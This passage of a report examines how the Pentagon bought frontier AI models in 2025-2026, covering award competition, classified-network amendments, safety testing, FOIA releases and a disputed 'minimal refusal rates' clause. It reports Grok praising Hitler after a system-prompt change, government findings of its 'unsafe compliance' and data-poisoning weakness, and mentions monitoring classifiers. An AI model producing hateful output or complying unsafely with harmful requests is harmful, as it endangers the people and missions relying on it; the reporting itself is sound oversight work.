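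The call also helps explain why the number of bidders is missing. CDAO, in an overview of its buying tools, describes the marketplace as a repository of "post-competition, readily-awardable pitch videos". So the competition takes place when officials assess a video and admit it, and a Pentagon office can then negotiate directly with a company whose pitch it likes. CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025), a later version of the rules, calls the process a "long-term, open call", and a call that stays open for months has no fixed group of bidders to count.

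The entry "Competed" may well be accurate in a limited sense. Any company could apply, and officials judged each pitch on its merits, but a company could pass without outscoring any other. The entry still matters because it keeps open the shortcut to a production award.

OpenAI's award came 46 days after the frontier AI call opened. CDAO presented the awards as proof that the Pentagon could buy at the speed of new technology. Making an award in 46 days is possible with a five-minute video and a standard agreement, but it would be more plausible if CDAO and OpenAI had been talking before 1 May. The argument over xAI provides some evidence that such talks took place.

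### Was xAI a late addition?

In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the xAI award. A former Pentagon contracting official said that the contract "came out of nowhere", when officials had been considering other companies for months (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). According to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, an article on the letter, Warren also cited reports that the Pentagon had not considered xAI before March 2025. In a later letter, Warren (2026) cited a July 2025 NBC News report whose headline attributes the claim that xAI was a late addition to a former defense employee.

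Warren was concerned that Musk might have influenced the award. He had been a special government employee with access to sensitive contracting information. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him and whether DOGE, the cost-cutting effort he had led, had reviewed it. She also argued that xAI's Grok chatbot was unsafe, pointing to antisemitic posts it had produced that summer.

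A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department answers members of Congress directly. xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions.

The public evidence for the claim is thin. It seems to come from one former official and concerns the period before March, so it doesn't show what happened between then and the July award. A late start would not be improper either, because the frontier AI call did not open until May, and a call that stays open is supposed to let newcomers in. xAI might have joined late because its models had only recently become good enough, or because it had only recently started selling to governments.

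If the Pentagon had been considering the other companies for months, as the official's account suggests, it was probably choosing its partners before it published the call. That would weaken the case for real competition in all four awards, and xAI would only have joined an existing shortlist. The early consideration could have an innocent explanation, because the marketplace accepted earlier pitches and some of the companies may already have had one there.

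CDAO could settle most of this by releasing the date and assessment of each company's pitch. These records would show whether xAI went through the same process as the other companies, but not whether Musk influenced the decision. Warren asked about that separately, but she has not produced direct evidence that he did.

### How the work grew in 2026

The agreements began as exploratory projects with few settled uses. In 2026 the Pentagon used them as a base for putting the companies' models on classified networks.

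The changes to OpenAI's agreement are the best documented. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on contract papers from the outlet's lawsuit and reported that later versions of the agreements added items for the companies to deliver, although the government blacked out the descriptions. OpenAI agreed to one expanded version on 6 February 2026, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). On 27 February it signed another, which allowed the military to use its services across classified networks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed days later to change the language on surveillance.

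xAI had reached its own deal for classified systems by 23 February, according to an Axios report that Warren cited. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* also mentions the xAI deal. Reports of Google's followed in the last week of April, and Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* says the company confirmed that the contract exists. Anthropic, whose Claude models already ran on classified networks through Palantir, refused the terms it was offered.

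On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group of companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI. The agreements are for "lawful operational use" on networks that handle secret data and on more highly classified networks. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the first press release named seven companies and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. A spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling details. The Pentagon did not say how much the agreements were worth or when the models would be available.

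| Date | What the Pentagon added | How the company got the work |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | OpenAI prototype | Program solicitation, recorded as "Competed" |
| 15 July 2025 | Google, Anthropic and (very probably) xAI prototypes | Same entry in each record |
| 6 February 2026 | Expanded OpenAI agreement | Amendment |
| By 23 February 2026 | xAI on classified systems | Reported deal, selection process not public |
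| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI on classified networks | Amendment |
| Late April 2026 | Google on classified networks | Reported deal, selection process not public |
| 1 May 2026 | Eight companies for classified networks, five of them without a 2025 frontier award | Selection process not stated |

The eight suppliers don't all sell the same thing, so there is less competition among them than the number suggests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described them as a mix of open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. A cloud company that hosts another firm's model doesn't compete with that model's developer the way Google competes with OpenAI. Breaking Defense also notes that NVIDIA backs Reflection.

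In July Warren (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon had chosen the eight. She was particularly interested in Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. CDAO's 2025 definition of frontier AI relied on performance in public benchmarks or similar assessments, so officials would have to judge a company without a released model some other way. A buyer might still reasonably want an early agreement with a promising open-source developer, but the May announcement described no criteria.

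### Why amendments matter

Even if the 2025 selection was perfectly fair, the Pentagon was choosing companies for a $2 million exploratory project, and a good choice for that may not be the best one to serve classified networks. Choosing who would serve those networks had much larger consequences, and in OpenAI's case the Pentagon did it by amending an existing agreement.

An amendment leaves outside companies with little to challenge. Oracle could protest over REAN because the purchase did not match the notice. A similar mismatch would be hard to show here, because CDAO's call covered almost any use of a frontier model and the agreement's description is hardly narrower.

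Amendments can also avoid the checks that apply to production, because the threshold for notifying Congress is five times higher for a prototype agreement. OpenAI's agreement had about $198 million left under its announced ceiling in March 2026, so the Pentagon could add well over $100 million of work to the prototype without the notice that a production award of the same size would require. There is no evidence that it has done this. HigherGov's March entry shows no sign of payment for the classified work, so either that work had cost nothing extra by then or the money came from elsewhere.

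Each amendment that adds a task could also disadvantage OpenAI by delaying when it qualifies for a production contract without further competition. The REAN case showed that work added to a prototype has to be finished before such a contract can be awarded.

The argument for amending the agreements is that nobody knew in June 2025 what the military would want from these models, and a prototype agreement is supposed to change as both sides learn. Repeating the selection for each change would defeat that purpose. Five of the eight companies in the May announcement had no 2025 frontier award, so the Pentagon did not limit the work to the original four. CDAO had also said it would keep using the frontier AI call in fiscal year 2026, which gave new companies a way to apply. These are good reasons to allow amendments, but they are weaker for a change as large as moving onto classified networks.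 For that change, the Pentagon could have published its requirements and invited every qualified developer to respond, without suspending the existing agreements.

### Competition, a divided sole-source award or a trial?

Legally, "sole-source" is probably the wrong label. CDAO had an open call in place that fits the awards, and all four are recorded as competed. But the sums are identical, and four companies pitching their own solutions would be very unlikely to all arrive at $1,999,998, so CDAO must have set the amount. It seems to have designed a standard package and offered it to each company it wanted. Companies may have really competed to be chosen, but the winners did not compete with one another on price.

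A buyer facing four plausible suppliers might have good reason to buy from all of them. Choosing one would mean guessing which would lead a year later, and $2 million each is cheap for the chance to compare them. The awards look most like a trial of the market because they combine small sums, open-ended uses and several suppliers at once.

A trial is useful if the buyer compares the results and moves work towards the better products. In July 2026, Warren asked how the Pentagon decides which model to use for a given task and what testing it does to compare them. She pointed out that the May announcement measured success only by how much staff used the tools. According to that announcement, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, in its first five months. But the portal did not yet offer every winner's product. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there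 only on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). During those five months the companies had equal awards but very unequal access to users, so the Pentagon can't learn from the usage figures which model its staff would have chosen.

Having several suppliers gave the Pentagon bargaining power. After the break with Anthropic, Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". By September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Warren, citing a *New York Times* report, objected that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept the military's terms. This was an effect of competition, but the suppliers were competing over how few limits they would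 place on the military. The public evidence doesn't show similar pressure on price or quality.

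## Does the buying route change how models are tested for safety?

Competition can improve quality only if the buyer measures quality, which for a frontier model includes safety in the agency's intended use. None of the buying routes comes with a standard safety test for AI, so an agency mostly gets the testing its officials ask for. The route affects when officials can ask, how much leverage they have at that point, and whether anyone can object if they don't ask.

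### When an agency can require a test

An agency can demand evidence of safety as a condition of bidding. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) distinguishes a floor, which a company must meet to be eligible, from a discriminator, which only improves its rating. An agency could refuse to consider models that the government hasn't tested, or it could score tested models higher. Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies adjust to it before anyone announces a requirement. Either approach works best when officials publish their scoring factors and apply them to every bidder, as in a FAR competition. CDAO's 2025 call for frontier AI initially asked only for a video pitch.

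Officials can also test products before they sign. According to GAO, the office that runs Maven awarded fairly small contracts to several AI vendors and tested their products before making larger purchases. GSA officials said they were also testing models before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi. White House guidance encourages this, but officials need to know what to test. Veterans Affairs officials who were buying AI to help assess benefits claims told GAO that they lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a vendor.

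An official normally has to authorize a system before it can operate on government networks. This applies however the agency bought the system, including through an OT. But the authorization mainly concerns security, such as who can reach the data. A chatbot can be secure in this sense and still invent facts in an intelligence summary.

Testing also matters during use, because both the model and the work change. FEMA bought AI that assessed disaster damage from aerial images, and its staff found that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor about these problems but left no record that other staff could use. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, but had retired the system by February 2026.

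A vendor can also change a model's behaviour overnight. In July 2025 xAI's Grok chatbot praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, blamed a change xAI had made to Grok's system prompt, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. A test from the week before would have missed the change. To guard against this, a contract has to require notice of such changes, let the agency retest the model, and give the agency a remedy if the results get worse.

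| Route | Testing by default | What officials must write in or negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| New FAR contract, competed or sole-source | The agency may check what it receives against the contract's requirements | Any AI-specific test, performance measures, retesting after updates |
| Order from a catalogue or other existing contract | Whatever the existing terms provide | Extra tests, as far as the existing terms allow |
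| Prototype OT | Nothing specific in the OT statute | Who tests, what they measure, who sees the results and what counts as success |
| Follow-on production OT | The company must have completed the prototype | Safety tests for production, unless the prototype agreement already required them |
| Purchase through an integrator | Whatever the integrator's contract provides | Access to the underlying model, and new tests when the integrator changes it |

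The Pentagon probably has the most leverage just before a follow-on production award. If the prototype agreement makes passing certain safety tests part of completing the prototype, the company must pass them to get the larger award without a new competition. Otherwise, the company can qualify without any safety test.

FEMA's disaster-planning tool is the clearest case of a buying route restricting testing, because staff used an existing contract that gave them no way to require tests after the award. FEMA had retired this tool too by February 2026. GAO gives no reason, so the lack of testing may not have been a factor. The case weakens the argument that ordinary procurement protects testing and OTs endanger it, because FEMA bought the tool through GSA's catalogue. Officials negotiating an OT can include a testing clause if they think to do so.

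### How did the Pentagon vet the 2025 winners?

After the July 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done to show that the four companies' models could be trusted for military use. A defense official replied that the Pentagon would assess the models' risks in military uses "as part of" the prototyping effort and was following "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to answer follow-up questions. The reply implies that most testing would come after the award, though it doesn't rule out earlier checks.

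Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the offices that the Pentagon merged into CDAO. He thought the official should simply have said that CDAO would work with each company to understand how it tests and evaluates its models, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. He favoured experiments but said that the military needs confidence in a model before using it in operations, and that this confidence has to come from both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run tests itself.

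He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. An agency that holds the weights can do much more testing than one that can only send requests to the model. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company does not share its weights.

Khlaaf went further and argued that the models had "clearly not been appropriately assessed". She pointed out that proper testing usually takes much longer than CDAO took to make the awards, and that the companies' published results suggested their models would probably fall short of the usual defense standards for critical uses. The timing supports her argument but doesn't prove it, because officials had probably been considering some of the companies for months, and the Pentagon at first committed little money to each. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental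 contracts might not need such testing, but thought these did, because CDAO had announced them as a way to address critical national security challenges.

She also cited the Pentagon's decision to halve its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of new military systems independently of the people who buy them. The office concentrates on major programs, so even at full strength it might not have examined four small prototypes. The cut seems more likely to matter later, if the Pentagon builds these models into larger systems that the office would normally check.

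Of the four companies, only Anthropic answered DefenseScoop's questions. A company official gave no details of tests done with or for the Pentagon, but said Anthropic carries out "rigorous safety testing", has an international certification for AI management, and does well on public rankings for resisting manipulation and for not making things up. The certification covers how a company manages AI, not how a particular model behaves. The rankings are more relevant, but they cover general behaviour, so a model can do well on them and still make mistakes with, say, a military logistics database.

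### Grok as a test case

In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, although several government offices had raised concerns about it. Warren (2026) listed these concerns in a letter to Hegseth on 15 March. The letter's account of government testing comes from one article, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which includes details that the letter leaves out.

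Warren cited a classified review by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. It found that Grok had security problems that other models did not. According to the article, the NSA did the review in November 2024, a date missing from Warren's letter. The review was eight months old when xAI won its Pentagon award and fifteen months old when the Pentagon agreed to classified use. xAI had released new versions of Grok since then, so the findings may have been out of date. But people who had reviewed Grok in government told the newspaper that recent testing showed it to be more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model relies on.

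A GSA team that studies AI wrote its own report and sent it to senior officials there. The team concluded that Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". A government system, however, could put extra safeguards around the model. GSA had also kept Grok off USAi, largely because of safety concerns, even though officials had recently been told to put xAI's logo on the site. Josh Gruenbaum, a GSA official, said the agency was following its established review process.

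Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems. Johnson left in February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. When the newspaper contacted him, he pointed to a post in which he praised his team. Under President Biden, CDAO had declined to use Grok. The newspaper's sources said officials at the time had trouble tracing Grok's training data, thought its safeguards were weak, and believed xAI had done too little red-teaming.

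All of this comes from unnamed sources in one newspaper, and the reviews are not public. Still, the sources describe separate concerns in three agencies under two administrations, which are harder to dismiss than a single complaint. Giga.law's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*, which reproduces the opening of the article, confirms that the warnings came before the decision on classified use.

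The Pentagon's statement to the newspaper did not address the specific concerns. A spokesman said the Pentagon was excited to work with xAI and planned to add Grok to GenAI.mil, which it did in August. There is a case for using Grok in some settings, since officials had found it good at playing an adversary in war games. The compliance that GSA considered unsafe might also appeal to a military that has asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". xAI had also accepted use for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon may have weighed the test results and decided that these advantages were worth the risk, but it has not publicly explained its reasoning.

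Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had put Grok through test and evaluation "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts". She overstated the norm, since even Khlaaf accepts exceptions for experiments, but the question is much harder to avoid when the model is for classified use. Warren also asked for the agreement, the safeguards against leaks and data poisoning, and an account of how the Pentagon had dealt with each of the NSA's and GSA's concerns.

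### What the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models from many companies. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

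The center works through voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The center can test models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Without the safeguards, testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would hide. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 assessments.

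NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main risks the center evaluates, and the center leads only unclassified evaluations. These tests mostly measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. A military buyer also needs to know whether the model gives reliable answers in the buyer's own work, because a model that can't help someone make a bioweapon could still misread satellite images.

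The testing agreements do not make testing a condition of winning government business. xAI's agreement came about ten weeks after reports that it had a deal for classified systems, and four days after the Pentagon announced its wider group of eight suppliers. Four of the eight, including the model developer Reflection, were not among the five companies with announced testing agreements.

The closest link between testing and buying is a March 2026 agreement between CAISI and GSA. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, the center supports evaluation on USAi. GSA says this support includes tools, help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and checklists that other agencies can use. The agreement could make civilian testing much better, but it doesn't require agencies to test.

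The center also receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that this could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

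A week after the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had also told the center to halt public reporting on its assessments while they carried out the order, according to Tillipman. The halt evidently wasn't complete, because the center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But if the results for American models stay private, an agency without its own access can't use them to choose between suppliers.

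### "Covered frontier models"

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models.

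The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Sources told Axios that it covers only closed-source models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. If Reflection releases its models openly, as its reputation suggests it will, the Pentagon could use them on classified networks even though the framework does not cover them.

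The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Outsiders can't easily check whether major developers are taking part. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

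The order doesn't make participation a condition of winning a contract, but Tillipman argues that it could become one because agencies can add it to their evaluation criteria and integrators can demand it of their suppliers. She compares it to FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, which began as White House guidance, became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and later became law. Most agencies can't judge a model's cyber capabilities themselves, so they have a good reason to rely on a central assessment.

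That seems plausible, but it is a prediction. A bidder could also present the label as proof of safety, although the NSA designates a model as covered because it has dangerous capabilities. Because the benchmark is classified, a company that lost a contract over it would struggle to show that officials had made a mistake.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from the same week, applies more directly to military purchases. It directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This requirement covers OTs as much as FAR contracts, but the Congressional Research Service's account of the memorandum mentions no test for whether a model meets it.

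### Is the route to blame?

The buying routes differ most in what happens when an agency ignores safety. In a FAR competition that lists safety as a factor, officials have to rate every bidder on it, and a losing bidder can protest if they misapply it. In a prototype OT, GAO won't review the scoring and the Court of Federal Claims might not. But a protest can enforce only the factors that officials chose, so if they leave safety out, even a full competition can select a model that nobody has tested for safety.

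The effect of the buying route on testing is hard to measure because an agency in a hurry tends both to choose a fast route and to test too little. FEMA's staff used an existing contract because of their deadlines. The Pentagon first funded Maven without clear requirements because it wanted the capability quickly, and added performance measures in the follow-on contracts. In a simple comparison of OTs with ordinary contracts, some of the damage caused by haste would appear to come from the route. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memo also called for faster adoption, whatever the route.

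GAO heard about a shortage of technical experts at every agency it reviewed. The shortage weakens testing on every buying route, but it probably does more harm in an OT, where the parties draft the agreement from scratch. One way around the problem is to buy testing separately, as the Army's Project Linchpin does with a contract for test and evaluation services, so that the agency doesn't have to rely entirely on the vendor's account of its own product.

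Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether testing was poor or merely hidden. The Pentagon might have tested Grok thoroughly before February 2026, and even a FAR contract wouldn't normally have required it to publish the results. But the warnings about Grok show that government offices had test results, so missing tests weren't the main problem. No public rule required the Pentagon to act on those results or explain why it didn't. Officials might have had to put their reasons on file if they had held a competition with safety among the factors. But xAI got access to classified systems through a later deal, and there is no public sign that rivals competed for it.

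The Pentagon's best reply is that a quick prototype is itself a form of testing. Paying four companies about $2 million each to try their models on military problems could teach it more than months of judging written proposals. GAO lists Maven's small trial contracts among the lessons other agencies could use, and Shanahan supports such experiments. The reply is convincing if officials decide in advance what counts as failure, keep unproven models away from serious decisions, and drop the ones that do badly. Khlaaf objects that experiments carry their own risks. For example, if a company adapts a model using sensitive military data, someone with access only to the model's answers may be able to extract some of that data.

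The timing of the 2026 deals also weakens the reply. OpenAI's prototype runs until June 2027, but in February 2026 the military gained the right to use its services across classified networks. xAI reached its classified deal about seven months into what is very probably a two-year prototype. If the prototypes were the test, the Pentagon approved both companies for sensitive work well before the test was over. It may have set conditions that each model had to meet first, some of which could be in the parts of OpenAI's agreement that the government redacted.

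## What can Congress, rival companies and the public find out?

The public learned about the warnings over Grok from unnamed sources who spoke to a newspaper, and about many terms of the Pentagon's frontier AI agreements from a lawsuit. Official publications usually show who got an award and roughly what it was worth, but rarely what the company promised to do, what limits it accepted or why officials chose it.

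### What becomes public routinely

The first sign of an award is often a short notice. The Pentagon's notice for OpenAI gave a value and a completion date, but DefenseScoop pointed out that it had no details of the capabilities OpenAI would build or the missions they would serve.

USAspending.gov, the government's main spending website, covers contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation but not other transaction agreements (OTs). OTs appear only in an older database that feeds the site, according to the journalist Jack Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. Someone who searched only USAspending.gov could conclude that the frontier AI agreements don't exist. The Pentagon also releases its contract data 90 days late, according to GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025). That delay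 would explain why reporters found no records of the four July deals in September 2025, since they would not have appeared until mid-October.

The records can reveal much less publicized deals. In October 2025 US Cyber Command signed a one-year prototype OT with OpenAI and committed the full $3.5 million at the start, according to HigherGov. That is more than the database shows as committed under OpenAI's better-known agreement, which has a $200 million ceiling. But the only description of the Cyber Command work is "AI platform training". Some details are also doubtful. The Pentagon announced that OpenAI would do most of its frontier AI work in the Washington area, while HigherGov lists the place of performance as Las Vegas.

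Records of ordinary contracts are easier to find, but they can be deleted. Poulson reports that the Pentagon confirmed deleting contract records related to Maven, and that a spokesperson cited two provisions of the FAR as justification.

The routes differ more in whether the agency has to explain its choice. For most sole-source contracts under the FAR, the agency must publish a written justification for using only one company. The OT statute requires no such document, even for a prototype that officials record as "Competed", so the public can get a better explanation of a sole-source contract than of a competed OT. However, Congress has relaxed the internal checks on sole-source contracts. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 raised the approval limit for these awards from $10 million to $100 million, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA What Government Contractors Need to Know*, so senior officials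 will presumably review fewer of them.

Prices tend to be easiest to find for catalogue purchases. Anyone can find out what agencies pay for ChatGPT under the GSA deal, because OpenAI announced the terms. Purchases through an integrator are probably the least open, because the integrator's agreement with the AI company is a private contract and the agency may not have a copy.

Rival companies can also get information through a bid protest. A protest makes the agency defend its choice in writing, and the public can then read what happened in the published decision. Most of the public detail about the REAN award comes from GAO's decision on Oracle's protest. But a company needs both a grievance and a forum that will hear it, and a company that loses a prototype award may not be able to protest at either GAO or the Court of Federal Claims.

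The 2026 act also lets the Pentagon withhold up to 5% of what a current contractor earns while its protest delays a new award. The contractor loses the money if GAO finds that the protest had no reasonable basis. This should mostly deter companies that protest to prolong their old contracts, since a weak but reasonable protest carries no penalty.

### What a FOIA request can reach

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. A signed agreement is an agency record however the agency made the purchase. But the agency can withhold classified information, trade secrets, confidential business information and anything another statute protects from release.

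Congress passed one such statute for OTs in 1997. Under the U.S. Code's *Research projects*, the Pentagon can refuse FOIA requests for certain company information for five years after receiving it. The rule covers proposals and their supporting documents, along with business plans and technical information that companies submitted in confidence. It applies to competitive and noncompetitive awards, and to companies that applied and lost. The section is about research projects, but the rule very probably covers prototype OTs too, because the Pentagon signs them under the same authority.

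A similar rule for ordinary defense contracts bars the Pentagon from releasing a bidder's proposal under FOIA unless the signed contract includes it. Protection under the OT rule lasts at least five years, with no exception for proposals that become part of the agreement. If an AI company's pitch becomes the description of work in its OT, the Pentagon could argue that this part of the agreement stays protected.

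The pitches that companies sent CDAO in May 2025 will be protected from disclosure until May 2030, by which time the models they describe will be long obsolete. The rule protects only what companies submit, so CDAO could not use it to withhold the date of each pitch or its own assessments, though it might still withhold the assessments under FOIA's exemption for internal deliberations.

### The lawsuit over the four agreements

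The fullest account of the agreements comes from a FOIA lawsuit that The Intercept, a news outlet, brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026, about fifteen months after OpenAI's award, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages it had obtained. They include the original agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and several later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

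The pages show that the Pentagon was buying advice as well as software. All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision under which the companies can receive datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to give the Pentagon classified and unclassified briefings on how US adversaries use AI.

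A buyer that doesn't yet know what it wants has good reason to ask the sellers. But the sellers then help shape the strategy that determines what the Pentagon buys next, and they get information that companies outside the group lack. Because the agreements are not public, a competitor such as Reflection would have had trouble learning that they included this arrangement.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks their upcoming models might create. The agreements justify this by citing the companies' experience and knowledge of what is coming. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that AI companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favoured risks that serve their interests, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessments instead. The conflict is real, but a company usually knows about its next model before anyone else, so the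 Pentagon would be foolish not to ask. The forecasts become dangerous if officials treat them as a substitute for testing, and the released pages don't make clear whether they do.

The amendment that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026, for work on classified networks, adds company engineers who can work inside the military at "theatre components" and at combatant commands, which run operations in a region or for a particular mission. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said the papers appeared to be the first to describe in detail how closely the AI companies and the Pentagon work together. She also argued that they cast doubt on the companies' promised limits, because the signed agreements mention "autonomous systems". That phrase is weak evidence, since it could refer to driverless supply trucks as well as weapons.

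The government blacked out much of the text that would show how far the work had gone, including the descriptions of deliverables added in later versions. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment.

The papers for Google and xAI have no section with that heading, but this doesn't show that the two companies accepted less oversight. OpenAI's section is in its agreement for classified networks, and a fair comparison would need the equivalent papers for the others, which The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release.

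The release let outsiders check one part of OpenAI's public account. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* had promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". The amendment confirms the engineers' role. Any role it gives the safety researchers may well be in the section that the government blacked out.

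### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

AI models sometimes refuse requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. One of the released papers would have required OpenAI to supply "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates". The list of what OpenAI had to deliver includes testing, evaluating and refining these models on national security problems. The paper does not specify the problems or the kinds of request.

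The paper is version P00003 of OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate document that it and the government signed on 6 February 2026. Together, the documents suggest that OpenAI accepted the clause.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans denied this, saying the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the released paper seemed to be an early draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed.

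The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the paper was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the question.

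Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested the paper might be a draft but was unsure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Days later, the government's lawyer said the paper "was not the final version" and that the Pentagon would provide the correct one, but gave no date. As of early December 2026, the correct version does not appear to be public.

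Evans's account fits the lawyer's final answer, and it is easy to send out the wrong version of an agreement that has been amended many times. But the Pentagon would have had to miss the mistake when it did its FOIA review, when it cleared the document for release and when its lawyer was asked a direct question. The Intercept has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it sued over copyright in 2024, but that doesn't affect what the government's lawyer said.

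A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true if the phrase had never been in a signed agreement, or if it had been in the 6 February version and the parties had dropped it from the version they signed three weeks later. Only OpenAI's denial rules out the second possibility. The 27 February version still has the heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text under it.

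On either account, the Pentagon wanted the clause, but it is less clear what the clause would have meant in practice. Khlaaf thought it probably referred to a model with few or no safeguards. But OpenAI could train a model to refuse less and still use separate safeguards around it. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes the company's plan to use classifiers, small models that monitor a larger one and can block some of its actions. It also reports OpenAI's statement that the company is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. The Pentagon could settle most of the dispute by releasing the signed definition of a Mission Model, which is probably a sentence long.

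The dispute also shows a limit of FOIA. The government either released the wrong document and confirmed it as the right one, or released the right one and then disowned it. Readers can't safely treat any of the other 400 pages as the final text without separate confirmation.

### What Congress asked for and received

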